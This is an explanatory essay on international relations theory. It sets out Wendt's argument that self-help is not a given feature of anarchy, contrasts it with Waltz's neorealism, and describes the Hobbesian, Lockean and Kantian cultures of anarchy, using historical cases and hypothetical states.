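# "Anarchy is what states make of it": does competition among states depend on shared ideas?

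## What do realists think anarchy does to states?

Realists, who treat power as central to world politics, hold that anarchy forces states to compete for it. Anarchy here means the absence of a government above states, so two neighbours with no common ruler are in anarchy even if they live in peace for centuries. Realists argue that without such a government each state must look after its own security, and that those that do it badly lose influence, then territory, and in the worst case their existence. The political scientist Alexander Wendt disagreed in *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992), arguing that the pressure to compete comes from how states have learned to see one another.

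Wendt aimed chiefly at Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* appeared in 1979. In *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), Wendt thought that scholars had probably cited Waltz's book more than any other in the field, though few of them still called themselves followers. Waltz had broken with an older realism that traced conflict to human nature. Its best-known proponent, Hans Morgenthau, believed that people are born with a will to dominate. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, a later article about his own theory, Waltz pointed out that Morgenthau had named two roots of conflict, competition for scarce goods and the evil in men, and had drifted towards the second even while discussing the first. Waltz wanted a theory that did not depend on human evil. He called it neorealism, and it is also known as structural realism.

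### Structure

Waltz wanted to explain why wars and alliances against the strong keep recurring, even though states differ greatly in government, religion and wealth, and change a great deal over the centuries. He looked for the cause in how states stand in relation to one another, which he called the structure of the system. He defined structure by three elements.

One is the ordering principle. Inside a country, some people and offices have the right to command and others have the duty to obey, so the order is a hierarchy. States are formally equal and none has the right to command another, so the order among them is anarchy. Waltz thought this had been true throughout the history of international politics.

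Another is the differentiation of the units, meaning the division of labour among them. Within a state, one body runs defence and another runs welfare, but states do not divide work among themselves this way. Each keeps order at home and defends itself abroad, so Waltz called them "like units". He expected them to stay alike for as long as anarchy lasts.

The remaining element is the distribution of capabilities, meaning how concentrated economic and military resources are in a few states. States with far more than the rest are the poles of the system. A bipolar system has two poles and a multipolar system has several.

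Anarchy and the likeness of the units are constants in this scheme, so they cannot explain why one period differs from another. Structure varies only with the distribution of capabilities. Waltz deliberately left out states' ideology, how warlike they are, and whether they are friends or enemies. He reasoned from the market, where an economist determines the structure of an industry by counting the firms and measuring their size, without asking whether the owners like each other. By this measure, the structure of world politics changed when the Soviet Union, one of the two poles, collapsed in 1991, but not when the Cold War ended in 1989. Critics, including Wendt, found the claim about 1989 hard to accept.

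### From anarchy to self-help

Waltz needed assumptions about what states want, because structure alone would not make states act. Wendt identifies two. One is that states put security above other goals, because they must survive to pursue any of them. The other is that states are self-regarding, meaning that each cares about other states' security only as a means to its own.

Combined with anarchy, these assumptions lead to self-help, a condition in which each state relies on its own power for security and expects no help from others. States have no police force to call, and a neighbour may come to the rescue only if doing so suits the neighbour. Waltz needs the assumption about self-regard as well as the one about security to reach self-help, because states that cared intensely about safety could still pool their security, each treating an attack on one as an attack on all.

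Under self-help, the measures one state takes for its own safety can make others less safe, a problem the political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. Suppose two neighbouring states want nothing from each other, and one fortifies the border and raises three new divisions only to protect itself. The other can't tell from the divisions what they are for, so it raises divisions too, and the first state now has more reason to worry than it had at the start.

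Status quo states are content with the existing distribution of territory and power. Revisionist states want to change it by seizing land, conquering other states or rewriting the rules. A security dilemma can lead two status quo states to arm against each other, so the realist argument does not require any state to be revisionist. How often this happens is disputed. Wendt accepts that status quo states sometimes stumble into arms races and even wars this way, but he regards it as the exception among them. In a system of revisionist states, by contrast, states have good reason to fear each other.

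### Competition and socialization

How does a structure, which is only an arrangement, affect what governments do? Waltz's answer has two mechanisms in it.

Competition is the more important of the two. States whose conduct fits the incentives around them do well and the others do badly, whether or not anyone understands why. Suppose that five kingdoms share a continent, and one replaces its feudal levies with a standing army because its king distrusts his nobles. It wins its next two wars, and one of the losers ceases to exist. Two other kingdoms copy the standing army, while the fifth does not and survives only as a dependency. A century later every independent kingdom has a standing army, although no one planned that outcome.

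This is selection among states, the process by which states, or traits of states, become rarer because they fare worse in competition. Each kingdom is part of the others' environment, and selection is the combined effect of what they do to one another, with nothing outside the system directing it. Waltz took the idea from economics, where every firm has to take the market price as given, though no firm chose it. He wrote that international systems, like markets, are "spontaneously generated and unintended".

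The example combines two processes. One kingdom vanished, while the other two survived and changed their ways. Wendt observes that Waltz's theory is unclear about whether it concerns the selection of states or of behaviour, though Waltz mostly writes about behaviour. Wendt later calls the selection of states natural selection and the selection of behaviour cultural selection. The difference matters because conquest can remove a state whatever anyone on either side believes about it, whereas governments copy others because they have noticed a success, drawn a lesson from it and decided that the lesson applies to them.

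Waltz's other mechanism is socialization, by which states come to conform to the common practices of the system. A new revolutionary government, for example, may reject embassies and alliances at first but later adopt both. The term is surprising in Waltz because he excluded social relations from his definition of structure. Wendt argues that Waltz could use it only by narrowing its meaning. A norm is usually understood as a shared expectation about how states should behave, whether it favours war or peace, but Waltz treated norms as regularities in conduct and left out the expectation. Wendt objects that dogs also behave in regular patterns, yet nobody calls that a society or says that the dogs are following a norm. If socialization also changes what states want or take themselves to be, then part of the structure they adapt to consists of shared ideas, which Waltz's definition excludes.

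Waltz drew several expectations from competition and socialization. States will balance, matching the power of a strong rival by arming or finding allies. They will hesitate to cooperate even when both sides would gain, because a partner who gains more may turn the surplus into weapons. They will become more alike. A world with two great powers will be safer than one with more, because two powers watching each other are less likely to misjudge their relative strength and need allies less.

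Balancing is the central prediction, and it has proved the hardest to test. Wendt complains that nearly any policy can count as balancing. A neorealist could interpret Soviet confrontation with the West during the Cold War as balancing, and Soviet conciliation at the end as balancing by other means. The realist Christopher Layne conceded in 1993 that Germany and Japan might take fifty years to balance militarily against the United States. A prediction that allows that much time has some value, but it rules out very little in the meantime. Competition as a mechanism is somewhat easier to test, because one can at least count the states that disappear and look at what the others copied.

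### How much aggression does the theory need?

Waltz can explain competition among states without assuming that all of them are predators. In *Anarchy is what states make of it*, a critique of Wendt that borrows his title, Davide Fiammenghi (2018) reads Waltz as saying that states vary in character and goals, that these may change over time, and that some states refuse to play power politics altogether. On this reading, Waltz claims only that the system stays competitive unless all states, or almost all, become permanently peaceful.

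Fiammenghi illustrates this with two imaginary systems. In one, state *a* faces a threat from state *b* and allies with *c*, although *a* and *c* loathe each other's ideology. In the other, separated from the first by centuries of cultural and economic change, *A* does the same with *C* against *B*. The states in the two systems have almost nothing in common, but the pattern of alliance is the same because in both cases the others had to respond to a dangerous state, even by doing something they found distasteful. They behave as if they were hard-headed egoists, and the argument doesn't depend on whether they are.

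This position is stronger than the caricature because it assumes less. To refute it, a critic would have to show either that peaceful intentions can become nearly universal and stay that way, or that a peaceful majority can contain the exceptions without going back to every state for itself. Showing that many states are peaceful is not enough. "Almost all" is imprecise, though, and one small aggressor surrounded by friendly great powers would presumably not return the whole system to competition. Wendt instead reads Waltz as tacitly assuming a world of cautious status quo states, which Fiammenghi considers a misreading.

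### Two tensions in the theory

Even on the modest reading, Wendt finds difficulties in the theory. One is that Waltz says anarchy makes states alike, but also says that international systems form when units that are already alike and self-regarding begin to interact. These claims cannot both be the full explanation, because a system cannot cause traits that its members had before it formed.

Wendt suggests that states may be alike because groups that lacked the capacity for organized violence died out in competition with groups that had it. Self-regard might be explained the same way, if trusting states once existed but did not survive. That may be true, but it would need historical evidence, and it would not follow from the mere absence of a world government. As the theory stands, self-regard is one of its premises. In 1992 Wendt challenged this part of the theory, the neorealist claim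 that anarchic structure leads states to self-help before they have had any dealings with each other.

The other tension is that markets discipline firms largely by bankrupting them, but Waltz concedes that few states now die. If so, elimination cannot be removing many badly run states at present, and such states may stay badly run for a very long time. Wendt points out that we should expect a low death rate where most states are content with what they have, because even weak states survive when no one wants to conquer them.

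A realist can answer that the threat of destruction is enough to make states compete. Governments remember the partitions of Poland in the eighteenth century and arm themselves, so states may rarely die because the survivors have learned well. This is a fair reply, but it makes the theory depend on learning rather than elimination, and what a government learns depends on whom it fears and which past cases it thinks resemble its own.

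Constructivism, the school to which Wendt belongs, starts from such questions. Nicholas Onuf introduced the term to the study of international relations in 1989, and the end of the Cold War, which had surprised every school, brought it wide attention. Wendt reduces it to two tenets. The first is that shared ideas, more than material forces, determine the structures in which people associate. The second is that these ideas, rather than nature, construct actors' identities and interests. An identity is what an actor takes itself to be, and the kind that matters most to Wendt is the role identity, which is whether a state takes itself to be another state's enemy, rival or friend. He describes his own constructivism as moderate. It accepts that material forces have some effects of their own and that domestic politics shapes much of a state's character. He also admits that world politics is a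 hard case for the school, because self-interest and coercion seem to matter so much there and law so little. But Wendt thinks the structure consists mostly of the relations of friendship and enmity that Waltz had excluded from it.

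## How does Wendt argue that self-help does not follow from anarchy?

In his 1992 article, Wendt accepts that states live in a competitive, self-help world but disputes the neorealist explanation for it. Neorealists held that self-help comes with anarchy, so states can learn to act more cleverly within a self-help system but cannot learn to escape it. Wendt replies that self-help follows from anarchy neither logically nor causally. If it followed logically, it would be a contradiction for states without a common government to look after one another's security. If it followed causally, one could imagine such states, but real ones would always end up fending for themselves.

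Wendt sorts relations between states into three kinds. In a competitive relation, each state sees the other's gain as its own loss. In an individualistic one, each pursues its own gains and is indifferent to the other's security. In a cooperative one, each treats the security of all as its own responsibility. Competitive and individualistic relations both count as self-help, so Wendt has to show that cooperative relations are possible under anarchy, which is harder than showing that states can leave each other alone.

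### The argument in steps

The article's argument comes down to five premises and a conclusion.

1. States act towards one another according to what they take one another to be.
2. Anarchy and the distribution of capabilities do not settle what states take one another to be.
3. States form their ideas of themselves and of others by dealing with each other. Before any dealings, a state has only an apparatus of government and a wish to survive.
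4. The first dealings between such states can lead to self-regard or to concern for each other's security, depending on what the states do.
5. An aggressive state can push others into self-help, but anarchy does not create the aggressor, and the damage depends on the relations the others already have.

Therefore self-help does not follow from anarchy, either logically or causally. Where self-help exists, states have produced it by the way they have treated one another.

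Wendt argues that power alone explains little. American military strength means one thing to Canada and another to Cuba, he points out, though both are weak neighbours of the United States, and British missiles worried the United States less than Soviet ones did. The realist Stephen Walt had already revised Waltz's theory to say that states balance against threats rather than power. Wendt takes this as support, because whether power is threatening depends partly on what others believe about the state that holds it.

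This refutes the claim that self-help follows logically from anarchy. A realist can easily accept that, since Waltz needed assumptions about what states want before he could get from anarchy to self-help. Wendt's argument depends mainly on the fourth premise, that first dealings can go either way. He more or less says so when he allows that states meeting for the first time might be in a situation where only the self-regarding survive. In that case neorealists would be right to treat self-help as fixed, even if states had made it themselves.

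In this part of the argument, Wendt sets aside human nature and domestic politics, as Waltz did, to isolate the effects of anarchy. He also simplifies by treating states as if they were persons, an analogy he calls merely suggestive.

### Ego and Alter

Wendt takes his model from symbolic interactionism, a school of sociology that goes back to George Herbert Mead. Its members hold that people act towards things according to what those things mean to them, and that they get these meanings from dealing with one another. Wendt imagines two parties, Ego and Alter, meeting for the first time. Each wants to survive and has some means of defending itself, but neither wants conquest.

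A realist would advise both to assume the worst, because a mistake could be fatal. Wendt answers that people inside a country could also be attacked at any time, and that society would be impossible if they always assumed the worst. Instead, they judge how likely an attack is from what others do.

Wendt's example is the arrival of aliens on Earth. If a thousand spaceships appeared and destroyed New York, people would treat the visitors as enemies. If one ship appeared with what seemed to be a message of peace, they would stay alert but probably try to reassure the visitors in return. Wendt argues that people have no basis for assigning a probability to either case before the aliens act.

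One of Wendt's reasons for not attacking first is that it would be foolish to make an immediate enemy of a dangerous stranger. This reason is selfish, since people who hold back because they fear a stronger visitor are still looking after only themselves. The example shows that anarchy does not make a hostile first move inevitable, but concern for the other side would have to come from what happens afterwards.

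Wendt divides what happens into four steps in his 1999 book.

When Ego acts, it signals which role it wants for itself (role-taking) and which role it wants Alter to play (altercasting). The two go together because a trader needs someone to trade with and a conqueror needs someone to conquer.

Alter then interprets the other side's move. Because the two sides have no shared code, Alter considers how many have come, which direction they are moving and what damage they have done, and asks what it would mean if it made such a move itself. It interprets this evidence using the ideas it already has. If something does not fit, Alter can revise its view or ignore the evidence and accept the risk.

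Alter responds on the basis of its new view, and in doing so takes a role and casts Ego in one.

Ego interprets the response, and the cycle repeats. After enough rounds, each side's private guesses become expectations that both hold and know the other holds.

A game theorist could agree with everything up to this point, since players in a game also learn what to expect from each other. Wendt adds that the exchange can change what the parties want. He relies on the principle of reflected appraisals, the idea that people come to see themselves as they think others see them. If Ego treats Alter as an enemy for long enough, Alter starts to see itself as Ego's enemy and acquires an enemy's interests.

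### The same meeting, played twice

Suppose two states discover the same uninhabited island at about the same time. It lies halfway between them and has the only fresh water in the region. Each state has twenty warships, and no higher authority governs them.

In the first version, Ego lands three hundred soldiers and mounts guns over the harbour. Alter's captain considers what his own government would mean by pointing guns at an anchorage, and reports that Ego intends to shut Alter out. Alter sends ten warships. Ego's commander, who had wanted the guns only to keep off pirates, thinks the ships are the start of an assault and asks for reinforcements. Within a few years both governments are building ships against each other, and when a minister proposes sharing the wells, the other side suspects a trick.

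In the second version, Ego sends one ship, draws water from one well and leaves the harbour unfortified. Alter's captain asks himself the same question and reports that Ego seems to want water, not a quarrel. Alter sends an unarmed ship with timber to repair the landing stage. Ego takes this as a sign that Alter is willing to share and suggests that the crews use the wells in turn. Ten years later the two navies patrol against pirates together, and when pirates attack Alter's ships, Ego's captains give chase without first working out what they will gain.

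The island, the fleets and the absence of a common government are the same in both versions. The outcomes differ because Ego made a different first move and Alter reciprocated each time. Had Alter seized the open harbour in the second version, Ego would have lost by its restraint and brought guns next time. Only the chase at the end, made without calculating gains and losses, takes the two states beyond self-help in Wendt's sense, because two states that cared nothing for each other could still have shared the wells for their own benefit.

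In the first version, each side's precautions confirmed a fear that had been false at the start. This is a self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that becomes true because people act on it. Wendt thinks realism can work this way. A government that expects others to play power politics treats them accordingly, and they learn to play it. Friendship can sustain itself in the same way.

The self-fulfilling prophecy also explains why such relations last. Drivers who all believe that red means stop confirm one another's belief at every junction, and none of them would benefit from following a different rule alone. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow each believed the other was an enemy, and by acting on that belief, each gave the other more evidence for it.

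Ego and Alter had equal fleets, but real parties are seldom equal. Each side tries to get its own definition of the situation accepted by rewarding conduct that fits it and punishing conduct that doesn't. The stronger side can do more of both, so the weaker side suffers more if it keeps its own view. Wendt quotes the political scientist Karl Deutsch, who described power as "the ability to afford not to learn". The kind of power that matters depends on the role at stake. Nuclear weapons, for example, may be of little use to a state that wants another as a trading partner. Columbus showed extreme indifference to the other side's definition when he proclaimed Spanish ownership of the New World to people who could not have known what he was claiming, and noted that they had not contradicted him.

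### What the parties bring with them

The states in Wendt's 1992 model first meet without any idea of themselves or of each other. Naeem Inayatullah and David Blaney objected in *Knowing Encounters* (1996) that real parties already have ideas about each other when they first meet, and that these ideas shape what they see. Wendt's later book contains a good example. When the Spaniards met the Aztecs in 1519, beliefs that each side had formed beforehand did much to shape how they dealt with each other, although the two sides shared none of those beliefs.

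By 1999 Wendt had conceded that Ego and Alter "are not blank slates". Each brings needs and ideas about who it is, and these ideas assign the other a role before either has acted. He supposes that the ideas come from earlier dealings with third parties. This concession does not support the neorealist claim, because anarchy does not produce inherited ideas any more than it produces new ones. But it does make the opening gesture less important, since a party that already believes strangers are savages may mistake generosity for submission.

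Wendt made another concession elsewhere in the book. Psychologists have found in experiments that members of a group almost always favour one another over outsiders. He concluded from this that, other things being equal, a new system of states is more likely to develop self-help than mutual aid. He added that favouring one's own side is not the same as attacking the other, and that rival groups can come to see themselves as one. Still, the fourth premise is weaker than it was in 1992, because first dealings can go either way but are more likely to lead to self-help.

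Recorded first meetings also make the model look incomplete. In *Constructivism and 'First Encounters'*, an E-IR essay, Ringmar (2020) complains that imaginary encounters yield whatever conclusion the theorist builds into the starting point, so he looks at historical ones. Off Trinidad in 1498, Columbus wanted to trade with about two dozen armed men in a canoe, but they would not come near. He ordered a drum played and told his young sailors to dance. The men strung their bows and shot at the ships, and Columbus responded with crossbows. Ringmar suggests that the men in the canoe may have taken the performance for a war dance, since no earlier exchange had given them a way to interpret it.

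When the British arrived in New South Wales in 1788, their officers described cheerful welcomes and everyone dancing together on the shore. Colonization still followed, with terrible results for the Aboriginal population. Wendt can account for this by the power of the stronger party. But where one side is so much stronger, his model and a realist's predict much the same thing, and the first gesture hardly matters. Ringmar draws a different lesson, that dancers come to know one another through their bodies in a way that constructivists miss when they treat every gesture as a sign to interpret. It is hard to see how this would apply to states, which have no bodies.

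### Predatory states

Ego and Alter had no desire for conquest, but some real states do have it. Wendt calls these states predators and thinks they give realists their best argument. The argument requires only one state to seek power. As Wendt writes, "One predator will best a hundred pacifists". Nothing protects the others under anarchy, so they must arm or suffer for failing to.

Wendt answers that anarchy is only a permissive cause of a predatory state's aggression, meaning that it does not prevent it. The active cause is whatever made the state aggressive. Waltz drew this distinction himself in his 1959 book *Man, the State, and War*, where he wrote that wars occur because nothing prevents them. Wendt accuses him of then moving from the claim that war is always possible to the claim that it may break out at any moment, even though a war can be possible for a century and remain very unlikely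 throughout.

How much harm a predatory state does depends on when it appears. With only two states, the victim must look after itself or suffer. With many, the outcome depends on how the others have come to see one another by then. If they already distrust one another deeply, they will struggle to form an alliance, and any alliance may fall apart once the danger has passed. If they have come to regard an attack on one as an attack on all, they will fight together even when the predator threatens only one of them. If the predator is too strong even for all of them combined, Wendt accepts that balance-of-power politics will return.

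How other states can respond also depends on where the aggression comes from. If it comes only from human nature or a state's domestic politics, they can only arm and wait until someone defeats the predator or it changes from within. If it comes partly from past mistreatment by other states, Wendt thinks better treatment might end it, and he includes appeasement among the possible remedies. He mentions Nazi Germany as a possible example of a state made predatory by earlier victimization. The example is awkward because Britain and France tried appeasement in 1938 and it failed. A grievance may help make a state predatory even if removing the grievance would not stop the aggression.

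Wendt has shown that anarchy produces self-help only when there are also predatory states. This result is more limited than it may appear, because self-help will still be the usual outcome if predators appear every few generations and one arrives before the other states have learned to trust each other. Waltz, as Fiammenghi reads him, could accept most of this, since he claims only that a system stays competitive unless nearly all its members become permanently peaceful.

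### Three ways out

In what Wendt calls a Hobbesian world, no state recognizes another's right to territory or even to existence. Wendt warns that states could not necessarily change such a world easily just because they made it. Self-help systems reward competition and punish altruism, so the first state to behave differently may not survive. Governments also have commitments to allies and voters that depend on their present role. A realist could accept Wendt's account of how self-help arose and still think it is now almost impossible to change. Wendt treats this as an empirical question and describes three ways the system could change.

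States can begin to recognize each other's sovereignty, the exclusive right to rule within their own borders. This takes little trust, since each need respect the others' borders only as long as they respect its own, but states must deal with each other often and be dissatisfied with how things stand. Once the practice has settled, Wendt argues, it changes what security means. A state comes to think of itself as having borders to preserve, and sometimes holds on to provinces it would be safer without. It leaves others' territory alone because that is part of being a sovereign state, and it can rely somewhat less on its own arms. Wendt argues that neither a lack of power nor the prospect of sanctions is what stops the United States from conquering the Bahamas. Sovereignty protects only those whom other states recognize, and Western states conquered and enslaved African and Native American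 peoples whom they did not recognize as sovereign.

Mutual recognition leaves states self-regarding, but it makes joint projects less dangerous. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of the remaining difficulty. Suppose two states agree to limit their arms. If both comply, each gets 3 points, and if both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each state scores higher by cheating, whatever the other does. The political scientists Michael Taylor and Robert Axelrod showed that repetition can change this. In tit-for-tat, a state complies in the first round and then copies the other's last move. If both states follow this strategy, neither gains by cheating as long as the chance of another round is at least two-thirds.

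In that account, the two states learn to comply, but their wants stay the same. Wendt thinks years of compliance may also change what they want. In the extreme case, each would come to value the other's points as much as its own. Mutual compliance would then be worth 6 to each and cheating 5, so neither would cheat even in a last round.

Wendt applied this argument to Western Europe, where many expected cooperation to break down once the Soviet threat had gone. He replied that after four decades of working together "the European states of 1990 might no longer be the states of 1950". Cooperation did survive, as he thought it might, but this only mildly supports his argument, because governments may simply have continued to find it useful. Wendt also admits that this process is slow, and that it fails where it is most needed, among states that already see each other's gains as losses.

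**Deliberate change of identity.** For hostile great powers, Wendt proposes a more ambitious process, in which a state sets out to change its own role and, by doing so, the other state's role. He draws on Mead's distinction between the "me", the part of a person that others' expectations define, and the "I", which decides how to play that part. His example is the "New Thinking" of the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in the late 1980s. Wendt does not claim to know how fully this was planned, but he interprets it as if it were a plan with four stages.

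First, agreement inside the state about its role breaks down. Soviet leaders had believed the Leninist doctrine that capitalist and socialist states are bound to be in conflict. They lost confidence in it as the country fell behind the West economically and militarily and the government lost legitimacy at home. Western reassurances that no one meant to invade also made it less risky for the state to change its role.

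Next, leaders examine how their own conduct has kept the old relation going. Gorbachev rejected the doctrine and recognized that aggressive Soviet behaviour had helped sustain Western hostility.

Then the state acts differently, using a technique called altercasting. Gorbachev treated the West as a partner before it had become one, hoping to remove its excuse for fearing the Soviet Union. He withdrew troops from Afghanistan and Eastern Europe and made deeper arms cuts than he asked of the other side. Wendt stresses that such steps must be unilateral and involve real sacrifice, since a distrustful opponent will dismiss steps that give up little.

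Finally, the other side has to reward the new conduct repeatedly over a long time. Otherwise, the state that moved first has only made itself vulnerable.

The Soviet case shows that a government can deliberately undo enmity through the same mechanism that sustains it. It also shows how much Wendt's route depends on circumstances that realists would emphasize, since economic and military decline gave Soviet leaders a reason to reconsider. Wendt added in 1999 that a state will restrain itself only if it believes that doing so won't hurt it badly, and that it may come to believe this by realizing that a modest nuclear arsenal is enough to deter attack. There was no time to complete the last stage, because the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, a few months before his article appeared.

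## What are the Hobbesian, Lockean and Kantian cultures?

Gorbachev tried to change how two particular states saw each other. But most states deal with dozens of others, many of which they hardly know, and a theory of the whole system has to explain what they expect of those states. In his 1999 book, Wendt argues that the system passes a tipping point once enough states treat one another as enemies. Governments then stop judging each state separately and assume that any state is an enemy simply because it is a state. They assume this even of a newly independent country that has done nothing hostile. Wendt calls the result a culture, meaning the dominant role in a system together with the shared beliefs that sustain it.

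States are enemies in a Hobbesian culture, rivals in a Lockean one and friends in a Kantian one. Each of these is a role, meaning a position that remains when its holder leaves, like the office of US president. Many roles are paired with a different role, as teacher is with student. Wendt thinks states can't easily maintain different roles while violence remains a danger, so he gives each culture a single role that all its members fill. The three cultures are ideal types, simplified models that real systems resemble more or less closely, and one region may have a different culture from the rest of the world.

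Wendt left constructivism around 2004 and later looked to quantum theory for a basis for social science, as he and Finnemore recall in *When "Old" Constructivism Was New* (2024). In a 2017 survey of international relations scholars, a quarter still chose constructivism as the best description of their own approach.

### Enemies

Wendt defines an enemy as a state that denies another's right to exist independently and will not limit its violence voluntarily. Only weakness, exhaustion or a stronger power will stop it. Britain and Argentina were not enemies in this sense when they fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982, because neither wanted to abolish the other. The belief that someone is an enemy need not be true. The Nazis really did threaten the existence of the Jews, but they also acted on their own fantasy that the Jews threatened Germany.

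A government that believes it faces an enemy will try to destroy or conquer the other state, even if it would rather live in peace. It plans for the worst case and so tends to ignore conciliatory moves. It watches relative military strength closely, because it expects an attack as soon as the other side can win. It may strike first if war looks near, and it fights without limits once war begins.

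This produces four tendencies in the system. War is frequent and unlimited, though material conditions can hold it off for a time. States that are too weak or badly organized for war disappear. Strong states absorb weak ones, so the number of states falls and power becomes concentrated. The strongest survivors balance one another, but the balances seldom last because no state shows restraint. Neutrality is nearly impossible unless geography protects a state, as it did Switzerland in the Second World War. Wendt notes that Waltz's theory does not predict the high death rate among weak states.

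### Rivals

A rival accepts that another state has a right to exist, govern itself and hold some territory, but not that it has a right to be free from violence. Rivals may therefore go to war over a province, and the border may move, but the loser remains a state.

A government facing a rival can look further ahead because its survival is not at stake. It may accept a bargain even if the other side gains more. It still needs an army, but it can rely more on allies where its own strength falls short, and it observes some limits when it fights.

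War remains normal and legitimate in such a system, and Wendt allows that it could be as common as it is among enemies. But wars rarely destroy states, and when one state conquers another, others tend to join together to restore it, as a coalition did after Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990. Very small states such as Singapore and Monaco flourish, and neutrality becomes a status that others respect. States still balance power, but the balance is steadier than among enemies because a state that falls behind does not expect to lose its independence.

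These predictions resemble Waltz's picture of world politics, and Wendt argues that Waltz was describing a Lockean culture. Waltz's states balance, want security more than power and seldom die. His comparison with the market supports this reading, since firms can compete on price only where something stops their owners from killing each other. If Wendt is right, neorealism is true only where states already believe that other states have a right to exist. A neorealist could reply that states gave up conquest because it began to do them more harm than good, and that the belief came afterward. Choosing between these accounts requires knowing why states leave each other alone, a question Wendt addresses with his degrees of internalization.

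In 1992 Wendt applied "self-help" to any system of self-regarding states, but by 1999 he regards only the Hobbesian culture as fully self-help. Lockean rivals look after themselves in their quarrels with one another, but the weak survive largely because the strong let them, and rivals may join forces when an outsider threatens to destroy one of them. As in his 1992 account, only recognized states have this protection, and in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries European powers refused to recognize many peoples who did not govern themselves in the European way.

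### Friends

Friends observe two rules. They settle disputes without war or the threat of war, and they fight as a team if an outsider threatens the security of any one of them. Wendt requires both rules because two states could live in peace without caring what happened to each other, or defend each other against outsiders while using force between themselves. He compares the second case to a husband who beats his wife but protects her from other men. The rules apply only to security, so friends can have serious conflicts over trade.

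Allies also fight side by side, but an alliance is temporary. Its members expect war between them to become possible again one day, and each knows that the other's army might then turn against it. Friends expect their relationship to last indefinitely, so each counts the other's forces as an asset. Allies and friends may behave identically in any given year. Wendt suggests that NATO may have begun as an alliance and later become something its members expected to be permanent.

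States that can count on each other to follow the rule of non-violence form a security community. Karl Deutsch and his colleagues introduced the concept in 1957 for a group whose members have "real assurance" that they will not fight each other physically. They called such a community pluralistic if its members remain independent states and amalgamated if they merge under one government. They found that pluralistic communities had the better record of keeping the peace, since a merged state can suffer civil war. The United States and Canada have disputes over fishing, trade and the environment, but the United States does not consider using force, even though Canada could not stop it from doing so.

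The rule of mutual aid leads to collective security, in which every member defends any other against aggression, even when its own safety is not at stake. Many scholars use the term only for arrangements that include all states, but Wendt thinks a region can have collective security even if the rest of the world does not. The two rules support each other, because peace with a neighbour is little protection against a third state, and few governments would keep defending a neighbour that might attack them.

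### Where the names come from

In *Three cultures of anarchy*, the chapter that sets out the scheme, Wendt describes his labels as metaphors and does not claim to follow the philosophers closely. Thomas Hobbes imagined that people without a government would be in a war of all against all, which only a common ruler could end. Wendt keeps the war but adds shared beliefs, which he finds missing from Hobbes's picture. He also notes that states are much harder to kill than people, as Hobbes knew. Wendt borrows the rights to life, liberty and property from John Locke. Immanuel Kant hoped that a world of republics would bring lasting peace. Wendt accepts that republics may be enough to create a Kantian culture, but leaves open whether they are necessary.

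Wendt adapted the three-part scheme from Martin Wight, an English scholar who sorted thinkers about international politics into Machiavellian, Grotian and Kantian traditions. Wight classified theories, whereas Wendt classifies the conditions in which states live. The meaning of "Kantian" changes most. According to a commentary on Wight quoted in the blog post *International theory three traditions* (2011), Wight's Kantian tradition included the ideologies of the Reformation, the French Revolution and communism, which set believers against unbelievers across state borders, whereas Wendt's Kantian states have stopped fighting one another. Wight's Grotians, named after the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, are the nearest to Wendt's Lockeans, but they match only loosely. *Grotian tradition in international relations* identifies that tradition with the conviction that law governs the whole of international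 relations, while Wendt's Lockean states accept the law of sovereignty but still regard war as a legitimate way to settle a dispute.

Wendt draws more on Hedley Bull, who argued in *The Anarchical Society* (1977) that states can form a society without a government above them. Bull said states form a system when they merely affect one another and a society when they also recognize common interests and rules, such as keeping promises, respecting property and limiting violence. He argued that realists, who thought only a central authority could create such rules, were assuming that international life must work as domestic life does. Wendt takes from Bull the idea that anarchy can have more than one structure, and his Lockean culture closely resembles Bull's society of states.

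### Why states comply

States can internalize the same norm to three degrees. At the first, a government follows the norm because others force it to, and it stops when the pressure stops. At the second, it has a real choice and complies for as long as it benefits from doing so. At the third, it thinks the norm is right and does not seriously consider breaking it. A culture shapes what states want, as well as what they do, only at the third degree. Wendt compares these degrees to those of burns, since a third-degree burn can happen almost at once if the heat is high enough, and states can likewise internalize a norm to the third degree very quickly.

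*Three cultures of anarchy* combines the three degrees with the three cultures in the table below. Each cell gives a state's reason for acting as it does.

| | Hobbesian: enemies | Lockean: rivals | Kantian: friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First degree: forced** | It fights because others would otherwise destroy it | It wants conquest, but stronger states prevent it | It would attack or stand aside, but fears a ruinous war or a catastrophe that threatens all |
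| **Second degree: it pays** | It conquers because everyone does and it expects to gain | It respects borders because security and trade are worth more to it than land | It helps others because it expects to benefit |
| **Third degree: right** | It values the struggle itself and needs an enemy | It regards other states' independence as their right | It treats other states' security as its own |

The rows correspond roughly to schools of thought. Realists explain compliance by force, neoliberals by self-interest and constructivists by belief. Neoliberals, whose leading theorist is Robert Keohane, argue that institutions can make it in states' interest to cooperate. Wendt complains that scholars usually consider only the diagonal, assuming that force explains war and belief explains peace. He thinks all nine cells are possible and that only evidence can show which one a system is in.

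Suppose that Upland, a large landlocked state, borders Lowland, a small state with a good port, and that Upland's army has stayed on its own side of the river between them for thirty years. Someone watching the river couldn't tell which of three reasons explained this. Upland may want the port and keep an invasion plan up to date, but be deterred by a naval power's promise to defend Lowland. Its treasury may have calculated that an invasion would cost more in lost trade than it would save in harbour dues. Or its ministers might never have considered invading, because they believe Lowland has a right to independence.

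Upland's reason for not invading becomes clear when circumstances change. If it held back out of fear, it invades once the naval power withdraws its promise. If it held back to save money, it does nothing until Lowland doubles the harbour dues, and then it recalculates whether to invade. If it believes in Lowland's right, it stays on its own side in both cases.

Now suppose a third state attacks Lowland, and Upland sends two divisions to help. If Upland is only an ally, it may just want to keep the attacker off its own border, and it will watch Lowland's army warily after the war. If it is a friend at the second degree, it helps because it expects the same help in return. A friend by conviction would treat the attack as an attack on itself. In all three cases, Upland and Lowland may argue about who pays for the troops, since Wendt expects disputes over sharing the burden even among real friends.

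A century earlier, Upland and Lowland had fought without limits. If they fought only out of fear, a truce that both could verify might have stopped the fighting within a year. If they fought for gain, a truce would have had to offer each more than it expected to gain from the next campaign. If the ruling families of both countries thought war against the other was the noblest thing a person could do, they would have rejected any truce.

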